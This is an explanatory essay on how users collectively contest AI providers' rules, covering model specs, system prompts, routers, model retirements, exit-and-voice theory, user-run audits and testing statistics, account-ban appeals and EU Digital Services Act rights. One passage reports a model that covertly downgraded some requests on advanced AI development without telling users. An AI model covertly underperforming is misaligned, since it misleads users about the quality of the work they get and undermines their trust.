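# How users can collectively contest the rules of an AI system

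## What the rules of an AI system are, and how people can oppose them

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, withdrew its GPT-4o model when it launched its successor, GPT-5. It soon brought GPT-4o back after what OpenAI (2026) described as "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", people on two of its paid plans. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT over the objections of users who had campaigned to keep it.

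A rule of an AI system is any decision by a provider that fixes how the system behaves, who may use it, what they may use it for or which version the provider offers. One example is the choice of which models remain available. A provider is the company that trains or runs the system and can change its rules. Contesting a rule means pressing the provider to change, withdraw or review it. Asking for an exception is different because it leaves the rule in place. If a novelist persuades a chatbot to write one violent scene, the rule still applies to the next novelist.

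Users contest an AI system's rules together by appealing, protesting, striking, withholding data, leaving, or bargaining for a binding say, though they rarely have any formal standing. A billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's staff decide how it answers them.

### The layers of rules

Training settles much of a model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, how it talks to someone in distress, and how readily it disagrees. Providers have started to publish documents that set out the behaviour they want. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), some rules are at "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override, and others are defaults, which both can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. A model should refuse to help build a bomb whatever the user says. If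 a user asks for a roast, the model should generally go along, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. Some defaults are harder to change than others. Tone can shift with the conversation, but the model should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to.

A user who dislikes a default can often switch it off alone with a one-sentence instruction. Users cannot switch off a root-level rule on their own, so anyone who objects to one has to get the rule itself changed.

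Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The public can comment, and OpenAI credits many past changes to outside feedback, some of it from public consultations. But the process it describes gives outsiders no vote. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, on subjects from autonomous agents to teenage users.

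OpenAI usually writes its rules up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and it concedes that training can lag behind the document or teach behaviour that contradicts it. An amendment is therefore a statement of intent, and a group that wins one still has to check whether the model follows it. Undoing a change can be much faster than making one. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

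Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The company was training on a text of this kind before the public could read it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the text was part of Claude's training. Anthropic published the official version in January 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments) long, over ten times the length of the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.5.

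The length and style of such a document affect how useful it is to someone making a complaint. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version suited to them. OpenAI says its own document is mainly for human readers, which makes it easier for users to quote a clause to the company.

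Product settings are separate from the trained model, and a provider can change them in a day without retraining it. One setting is the system prompt, instructions that the provider adds to every conversation and users do not normally see. In January 2026 OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Another setting is the router, the software that picks which model answers. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant even when the user had chosen certain other models.

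A setting can also change by mistake. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at its Standard and Light levels. The same update accidentally shortened the Extended level, so people who had picked Extended got less thinking time than they had chosen until the company restored that level on February 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, administrators of business accounts can control which models their colleagues use, so a worker with a complaint may need to take it to an administrator instead of the provider.

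Usage policies govern people rather than the model, setting out how they may use ChatGPT or the API, through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI treats these policies as separate from the Model Spec and lists monitoring and enforcement as further layers. A provider can change a usage policy unilaterally, subject to any notice its terms and local law require, and can suspend an account immediately. Rules on who gets which model work in a similar way. Free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna but not the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for cybersecurity defenders the company has approved.

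The provider alone decides when to retire a version, and the notice it gives varies. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' warning before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Later that year it gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for a model called o3. Developers get more notice. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a company email that announced a set of API shutdowns three to six months ahead, and GPT-4o stayed in the API after it left ChatGPT. Models can also be short-lived. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and plans to remove it from ordinary chat on December 23, according to a November 23 notice republished in Releasebot's feed *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A campaign to keep the model that took six months to organise would be too late even if it began on the day of release.

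Contracts with companies and governments are the layer that outsiders see least. Both parties must agree to change one, often at renewal, and the terms are frequently confidential. Their effects tend to appear as exceptions to the rules for everyone else. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that large business customers kept the GPT-5 models until February 19, 2026, six days after most users lost them. When OpenAI stopped affected Enterprise customers from creating new custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) in October 2026, it exempted workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Similarly, under Anthropic's reservation about specialised models, a group could win a change to the constitution without affecting a model that one particular customer uses.

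### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the thinking about how people respond to decisions like these goes back to the economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman observed that any firm or organisation will sometimes let its quality slip, and asked what makes managers notice and correct this. He found two mechanisms, which are exit, when customers stop buying or members leave, and voice, when they complain, protest or propose something better, to management or to anyone else who will listen. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and adds that people can use both.

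Exit works through lost revenue, which shows managers that something is wrong but not what. It also works only in moderation: if every customer left at the first disappointment, the firm would collapse before it could recover. Hirschman thought the best case was a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the firm, and inert ones, whose money pays for the repair. Voice takes more effort than exit, but it gives managers the reasons for the complaint.

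The alert customers are also the best critics. When a firm raises its price, the first to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying, but when quality falls, the first to leave may be those who valued it most, if they can find and afford a better one. Hirschman's example was a state school in decline. Parents who care a great deal about education, and can pay, move their children to private schools. The school loses the people who would have seen exactly what was going wrong and fought hardest to fix it, and since its budget does not depend on fees, it is under little pressure to improve. Hirschman had seen something similar in Nigeria, where the railways kept running badly despite competition from trucks. Dissatisfied shippers switched to trucks, and public money covered the railways' losses.

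The same could easily happen to a chatbot. A programmer who tests every new version and can say precisely which kind of answer got worse is also the person most able to switch to a rival within an afternoon. If these users leave without complaining, the provider sees subscriptions dip and hears mostly from users who noticed less.

The possibility of exit can still strengthen voice. A complaint carries more weight when the provider believes the complainant might leave, which requires a usable alternative. Such a threat is a credible exit. It is one form of leverage, which is a group's ability to withhold something the provider needs or impose something it wants to avoid.

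Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* analyzes the relationship using game theory. Members lose something by leaving, and leaders can prevent an exit by choosing a suitable policy. Voice, the capacity to take part in setting policy, also requires members to give something up, but it earns them a share of the surplus from avoiding an exit. In an invented example, a provider would lose 100 if a group left and would have to give up at least 30 to keep it, so avoiding the exit is worth 70. A provider that decides alone gives up only the 30 and keeps the whole surplus, but a group with some power over the decision can bargain for part of it.

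Hirschman never fully resolved a tension between exit and voice. People who can leave easily have less reason to develop voice, while those who can't leave have every reason to speak up but little to threaten with. He wanted exit to be possible but not too easy. The events of 1989 later led him to revise the idea that exit weakens voice. In a 1993 article on the end of East Germany, he described the two working together that year, when mass emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

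Whether exit or voice moves companies more is partly an empirical question, and theory gives only limited help. *Exit vs. Voice*, an economics working paper on divestment, boycotts and shareholder engagement, concludes that in competitive markets voice does more than exit to make firms behave responsibly. It finds that private and social incentives to use voice align for well-diversified investors. But subscribing to a chatbot doesn't make someone a shareholder, so the result applies only partly to subscribers.

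Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is the attachment that makes people stay and speak up when they could leave. It delays exit, which gives voice time to work. It also gives an eventual threat to leave more weight, because the provider knows these people would rather stay. Later critics pointed out that loyal people sometimes keep quiet. AI users may also stay without any attachment to the product because of switching costs, meaning the money, time, stored history and habits they would lose by changing provider. The provider can hardly tell these users from loyal ones until a better alternative appears.

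Boycotts and strikes lie between exit and voice. Hirschman called the boycott a hybrid because participants stop buying, as in exit, but also announce a demand and promise to return once the company meets it. Strikers likewise withhold their work while keeping their claim to the job. Both actions hurt the people who take them as well as the target, and both depend on the promise of return, because a company that expects to lose the boycotting customers for good gains nothing by conceding. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT fits this description to the extent that its participants would have returned on stated terms.

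### Voice that binds and voice that does not

Hirschman used the word "voice" for both a letter of complaint and a vote. Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish two kinds of voice in *Effective Voice*. Affective voice, such as debate, tries to move or mobilise whoever hears it, but the people in charge can ignore it. Effective voice, such as a vote, has a binding result through a transparent process and so gives participants direct control over policy.

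By that test, the users who got GPT-4o restored in 2025 successfully exercised affective voice. But they had no procedure to use when the company changed its mind.

Online services offer users plenty of affective voice. Frey and Schneider describe "like" and "mute" buttons as pressure valves, which let people adjust their own experience without making any collective decision. The rating buttons under a chatbot's answers seem to fit this description too, since users cannot see how the provider weighs their ratings. Leaving can be just as ineffective if the user stays with the same company. Someone who quits a community on a social media platform in disgust usually remains on the platform, and the company may even learn something useful for its advertising. A ChatGPT subscriber who switches from a disliked model to another in the same menu is in much the same position, because they are still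 a subscriber.

Binding procedures exist, but their force varies. On Madrid's CONSUL platform, the city council must consider any proposal supported by one percent of the city's population, but it need not adopt it, so citizens control only the agenda. Facebook formally went further in 2009, when it let users vote on a policy change. The result would have been binding if 30 percent of active users, about 60 million people, had taken part. About 600,000 did, one percent of the number required. Frey and Schneider do not claim to know why, but they suggest laziness, ignorance of the vote, low stakes, the obscurity of terms of service, and dislike of both options as possible explanations.

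They do not rank effective voice above affective voice either, and they warn that a transparent procedure can attract people who want to manipulate it. Still, if a provider makes a concession only because it was persuaded, the concession lasts only until the provider changes its mind.

### Free riders and thresholds

Users who dislike the same rule won't necessarily campaign against it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation. If a provider changes a rule for everybody, the users who did nothing benefit as much as those who organised, so each user has a reason to be what economists call a free rider and let the others do the work.

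Suppose a user would gain 10 from a changed rule and would give up 1, in time or money, to join a campaign for it. Joining benefits the user only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, since a 10-point increase is worth 1. One person might do that in a group of five, but in a group of 50,000 one more signature makes almost no difference, so self-interested users don't join. Yet they would all be better off if everyone did. If all 50,000 joined and this raised the chance of success from zero to one half, each would expect to gain 5 and give up 1.

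Olson's calculation points to three remedies. Organisers can reduce the burden of taking part, split a large group into small ones where each member counts, or offer a benefit that only participants receive, as a union does when it provides legal help to its members. The calculation also omits people who join from a sense of duty or because they enjoy the company. They may find taking part little burden, or even rewarding, which is one reason campaigns happen more often than the calculation alone would suggest.

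Even in a binding vote with a quorum, one extra voter changes the outcome only if turnout is one vote short of the required number. Turnout in Facebook's user vote was more than 59 million short.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter added the effect of people watching one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he assumed that each person joins once a certain number of others have joined, and that this number, the threshold, differs from person to person. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are taking part. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, even though the crowd's opinions would be almost identical.

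Turnout is therefore a poor measure of how many people object to a rule, and a provider may be wrong to cite a small protest as proof that users are generally content. In the model, people can also see who has already joined, but chatbot users mostly cannot. Each of them meets the rule in a private conversation, and someone who gets a refusal, or a worse answer than last week's, cannot directly tell whether thousands of others got the same.

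## Finding the rule, proving its effect and choosing a method

Users encounter a rule individually, so a group must first show that many separate bad experiences come from one decision by the provider. Sometimes the provider has written the decision down. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people who read its system card, a 319-page safety document, found that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. Testing would have been a slow way to discover this, since users got no notice. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible, but it kept the limit, which Willison (2026) would have preferred it to drop too.

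It makes sense to start with the system card, changelog and release notes, because reading them takes little effort. If they don't explain the problem, the group has to collect its own evidence.

### Gathering evidence together

The simplest tool is a shared log. Each member records the date, product, chosen model and settings, exact prompt and full answer, even when the answer was fine. The group can then compare its dates with the provider's. OpenAI's release notes date a change in GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to January 22, 2026, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records, with dates, a September 2025 incident in which some Claude models gave worse answers.

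A log only covers what people happened to ask. To isolate a change, members need to send the same prompt many times, from several accounts, before and after the suspected date. They should use new chats with memory switched off, because earlier conversations can alter the answer. Running the prompts on a dated snapshot, a frozen copy of a model that some providers offer through the API, also helps. If the chatbot's behavior has changed but the snapshot's hasn't, the group's own prompts and scoring probably didn't cause the change.

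Sometimes no suitable snapshot exists. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI's latest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, although the company kept updating the model in ChatGPT after that. Users who preferred the later version had no copy of it to test against once it was gone.

A dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows how much a group can learn from logs. In the spring of 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file, edits code or runs a command. She found that Claude had stopped reading widely before it changed code and was making more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading some of the data (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave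 of user backlash*). He said Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it.

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
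- On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. It withdrew this on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The users were right that the tool had got worse, but no single rule was the cause. A good report was enough to get the bug fixed, but the default was a choice that users had to persuade Anthropic to reverse. Anthropic credited the people who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

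InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the three causes, though Anthropic's account did not verify every claim. The dates matched less well, because she placed the start of the shift in late February, before the first of the three changes. Logs also could not establish Anthropic's motive. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that many users suspected the company had weakened Claude to save money or free computing power for its next model, which the company denied.

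### Audits by ordinary users

People tested algorithms this way before chatbots became common. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which users noticed a problem during normal use, told others, tested possible explanations and sometimes got a remedy.

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatic preview cropped the colleague out. He flipped the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image and found that the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using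 it. After the users' tests it promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. A complaint in 2019 that the same software cropped out women's heads had attracted few testers and little effect had followed.

Guests on the travel site Booking.com found a simpler fault. The site calculated an overall score out of 10 from their ratings of parts of their stay, but guests who picked the lowest option for everything got 2.5 instead of the 0 or 1 they expected. The site gave them no way to talk to one another, so they wrote warnings in their reviews. A researcher who had run into the same problem later formally audited the scoring system. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think these changes were probably an indirect result of the audit.

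The Booking.com rule was easy to prove because the same ratings always produced the same score, so one careful guest could demonstrate it. The rule used by the review site Yelp was harder to prove. Business owners believed that Yelp hid favourable reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising, and many said their good reviews had vanished after they turned down a sales call. Other users thought the filter just hid reviews by people who had few friends on the site or no profile picture. Outsiders could not tell the two explanations apart, and the owners' lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence. Their campaign still got far more publicity than the Booking.com one, even though the Booking.com users had proved their claim.

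### The routing dispute of September 2025

The ChatGPT router was even harder to audit, because it chose a model based on each message's content. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On September 27, users on X reported that a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented, was answering some of their messages.

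Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that weekend that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said it switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask would not easily notice the switch. Users also couldn't turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

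Users could therefore establish from the technical data behind the replies that the model they had selected was not always the one that answered. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges from one user's tests and found that some messages with no sign of distress had gone to the safety model. For example, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the user's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model.

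Lex concluded that any emotional or personal message would trigger the router, but the data could not show this. The two prompts differed in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in a conversation. Lex also started with the messages that the router had diverted and looked for what they had in common. To show that emotion always triggers a switch, Lex would have needed to count the emotional messages that the router did not divert. Lex also treated acute distress as the limit, when OpenAI had offered it as an example. Still, Turley's description was much broader than that example, so users had reason to complain that OpenAI had not told them what to expect.

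None of this evidence showed how often the router switched models across all users, why it rerouted a given message, or whether the safety model's answers were worse. It was hard for one user even to tell whether a switch came from the routing test or a bug. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber reported that support staff had blamed the test, but suspected a bug and asked whether others were seeing the same thing.

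A group could have run a better test by writing pairs of messages in advance, identical except for one emotional phrase, and having many members send them in new chats and record the name of the model that replied. People kept complaining about routing after users discovered it. Wu classified 57,419 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that 7.91 percent were mainly about routing and similar interventions in how the model behaved.

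### How strong a comparison is

Suppose a group sends a chatbot 100 questions about medicines before an update and gets 12 refusals. After the update, the group sends 100 again and gets 25. The refusal rate has roughly doubled, but some of the difference could be luck, since a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

A standard check starts by assuming that nothing changed. The best estimate of the refusal rate is then 37 in 200, or 18.5 percent, and the typical chance variation in the gap between the two rates, its standard error, is

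√(0.185 × 0.815 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

The observed gap of 13 points is about 2.4 times the standard error. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would turn up two or three times in 100. That is fairly good evidence of a change, but the size of the change is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 24 points. With 1,000 questions on each side and the same rates, the interval would be about 10 to 16 points.

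This calculation treats every answer as independent. If the group asked ten questions ten times each, and two of them produced all the extra refusals, it has learned little about medicines beyond those two questions. The result is also weaker if the group tried many subjects and reported the most striking one. With 20 independent subjects and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one would show a gap this unlikely is about one in three.

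The measured increase could also have causes other than luck. Members may have worded the second set of questions more bluntly, or the person counting refusals may have become stricter after hearing about the update. The provider may also be running an experiment on some of the accounts. A group can deal with much of this by fixing the wording in advance, having someone score the answers without seeing their dates, and putting the same questions to a snapshot. If the snapshot's refusal rate rose from 11 to 13 percent over the same weeks, about 11 points of the chatbot's 13-point increase would still need explaining.

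Most groups can't run enough tasks to detect a small change. In broader tests, Anthropic found that the instruction to write less had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent. If that meant completing 77 tasks in 100 instead of 80, users would need to run roughly 3,000 tasks with the instruction and 3,000 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Counting complaints cannot replace testing. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI models and rated 38 percent negative and 20 percent positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent by late 2025. A group that finds many angry posts after an update therefore has to show that there were fewer before it and that the increase is larger than the existing trend.

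Even a convincing test shows only that behaviour changed. The cause might be new training, a line in the system prompt, the router or a bug. If the chatbot refuses more often but the same model in the API doesn't, the most likely cause is a product setting.

### Choosing a method

In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases in which people without formal control over an algorithm tried to remedy harm it caused. They found 169 responses and sorted them by how each one used power.

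Protecting responses, such as rewording a search to avoid offensive results, make the system safer or more bearable for its users. They work quickly but do not change the rule, and the system limits what they can do. For example, Booking.com guests could not get their ratings below 2.5, however they adjusted them.

In pressuring responses, people try to make those in charge change something. When an algorithm set grades for the A-level school-leaving exams, students and teachers protested in many countries, and the authorities replaced its grades with teachers' own. Lawsuits and campaigns for new laws are also pressuring responses.

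Strengthening responses build a group's capacity to do either of these things later. Investigation is the clearest example. San Diego residents who opposed "smart" streetlights first read the project's documents, then used what they learned to lobby the city council and brief journalists.

Many actions serve two of these purposes. Withholding data, feeding a system false data, disabling it or filing a formal complaint can both protect people and put pressure on a company. Publicity adds pressure and attracts supporters. Affected people protect and strengthen each other by talking. DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure which responses worked, so their scheme describes the options without ranking them.

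A group that wants the rule itself changed needs more than protection. Its choice among the other methods depends on which layer the rule belongs to and what the provider needs from these users.

| Layer of the rule | What the provider needs from the group | Method that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Good examples of failures, and data to train on | Publish a repeatable test and propose new wording for the published rules; withhold or coordinate data if the group supplies enough of it |
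| Product setting, such as a system prompt or router | Accurate fault reports and satisfied subscribers | Report it if it is a bug; protest publicly, with the test results, if it is a choice |
| Usage policy or account suspension | Compliance with the law and with its own terms | Appeal individual decisions, then pool them in a legal or regulatory complaint |
| Availability of a version | Continued subscriptions | Protest before the retirement date; threaten to leave together if a usable alternative exists |
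| Contract with a company or government | Renewal by the customer, the labour of its workers, and its reputation | Press the customer if the group belongs to it; strike if the group supplies the labour; otherwise boycott |

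## Appeals and legal complaints, and when they reach the rule itself

An appeal is a request that someone review a decision about one user or one item. Someone who loses an account can appeal to the provider, then in some cases to an outside body, and after that to a regulator or a court. Most of those who hear these complaints consider only whether the provider applied its rule correctly, so a user can win without changing the rule.

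### Appealing to the provider

Anthropic bans accounts that break its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, and it lets banned users ask for a review. It published totals for the second half of 2025 in January (Anthropic, 2026) and for the first half of 2026 in July (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
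|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, so the number of appeals per ban barely changed. The overturn rate (the share of appeals that led Anthropic to reverse a ban) roughly tripled. This could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake in 2026, that its reviewers became more lenient, or that people with good cases became more likely to appeal. Some reversals in the second column may also come from appeals filed during the period the first column covers.

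Neither rate measures how many bans were wrong. Suppose that each of the 42,000 reversals corrected a real mistake. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made only those 42,000 mistakes, about 0.4 percent of bans. If it was wrong about users who didn't appeal as often as about those who did, it made about 1.2 million. People who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, which would keep the true number well below 1.2 million. But honest users who give up or move to a rival chatbot don't appeal either. And because Anthropic judges the appeals itself, it won't correct a mistake that its reviewers and its detection software both make.

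The totals also combine bans under quite different rules. Someone banned for using Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can appeal by arguing that they were somewhere else. If they weren't, the ban was correct, and they can't use the appeal to argue that Anthropic should serve their country. So a provider that enforces a bad rule accurately will have a low overturn rate.

OpenAI's procedure has the same limit. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI invites users who think it made a mistake to appeal by email or through its support service. It promises to reverse the enforcement action if the appeal succeeds, but makes no promise about the policy behind the action. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI stated that all the moderation it did on its own initiative was based on its terms and policies. The job of the human agents who reviewed appeals against account terminations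 was to apply those rules.

Outsiders can't calculate the same rates from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but none for bans or appeals. The company reports complaints from EU users separately and warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that such data may not be comparable across services. Google publishes counts of appealed and reinstated YouTube videos, but these don't cover suspensions from its chatbot, Gemini.

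Users can also report a harmful answer, which is separate from appealing a ban. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this by posing as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and filing 20 reports through OpenAI's EU form. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one account are too few to establish OpenAI's usual response rate.

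### Outside review in the European Union

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, gives users of online platforms a legal right to complain. A platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes or hides their content, suspends their account or stops them earning money from what they post. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the replies, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software.

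Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement.

Many complaints under Article 20 succeed. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, nearly 50 million. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* puts the share at about four in ten for the second half of 2025, based on self-reported figures dominated by a handful of very large platforms. Both rates are far above Anthropic's 10.6 percent, but most of these disputes have little in common with a chatbot ban. A platform can have a high overturn rate because it takes down too many photos, even if it bans no one.

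Fifty million reversals suggest a lot of bad enforcement, but Article 20 requires a platform to correct only the decision in the complaint. The platform can repeatedly restore the same kind of post without changing the policy or software that removed it.

Outside review is less common, and its results depend heavily on whether the platform cooperates. Pingen reports more than 1,800 cases, with the platform losing 52 percent of those resolved. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that covers six social media services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, provides a fuller record. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes, about half within the centre's remit, and about 10,300 decisions.

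The Centre's reviewers saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of those decisions. They disagreed with the platform in 1,714, which is 59 percent of the cases they reviewed and 17 percent of all decisions. In the 7,378 decisions without review, or 72 percent of the total, the platform sent no content and the Centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults, users won 88 percent of all decisions. None of these figures measures the overall error rate of moderation, because users chose which decisions to dispute and platforms largely determined which ones the Centre could examine.

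Disputes over suspended accounts, which most resemble a chatbot ban, went worst. By March 2026 people had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions. More than 5,000 fell within its remit, but it received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. If the user then wins by default, the platform can still ignore the decision, and the Centre hears from frustrated users every week.

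Some platforms do comply. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre agreed with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. In such cases the Centre considers whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds, so it would have rejected a complaint that Meta should allow unblurred nudes.

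Internal complaint systems also have trouble meeting the law's requirements. KPMG compared independent DSA audits and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions in 2024/2025. It singled out Article 20, which covers internal complaint systems, as one of the worst.

### How far these rights cover an AI assistant

Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public. Custom GPTs in OpenAI's public store and posts on its developer forum fit this definition well, but ordinary conversations with a chatbot don't, because nobody else can see them.

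The list of decisions in Article 20 is also narrow. It covers what a provider does about information that users supply, such as hiding it or suspending the person who posted it. It does not include a model's refusal to answer, a router's switch to another model, or the retirement of GPT-4o. It is less clear whether Article 20 covers a ban over private prompts, because it includes account suspensions only by online platforms, and a ChatGPT user has one account for both public and private features.

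The companies' own documents don't settle this. OpenAI's DSA report covers ChatGPT itself, along with ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats some aspects of Claude.ai as within the Act and others as outside it, but the overview doesn't list them. A banned Claude user who wants outside review would first have to find out whether the Act covers the ban, and then find a certified body that takes such cases. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't cover Claude or ChatGPT.

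On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI assistant in that class. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In its help article *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI later reported an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 30.

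The designation gives users no new right of appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, not large search engines. Instead, it requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. These duties begin four months after notification, by January 2027 according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

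Such an assessment can address a rule itself, which an appeal can't. Article 35 lists ways for a company to reduce the risks it finds, including changes to its terms and conditions, the design of its service and its algorithms. OpenAI first chooses the measures, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. Users can only supply evidence, and their complaint must match a risk that the Act recognises, such as harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors or health. A group whose members can't get lawful medical information from ChatGPT could argue that the refusals restrict freedom of information. People who simply preferred an older model's personality would find it harder to link their complaint to a recognised risk.

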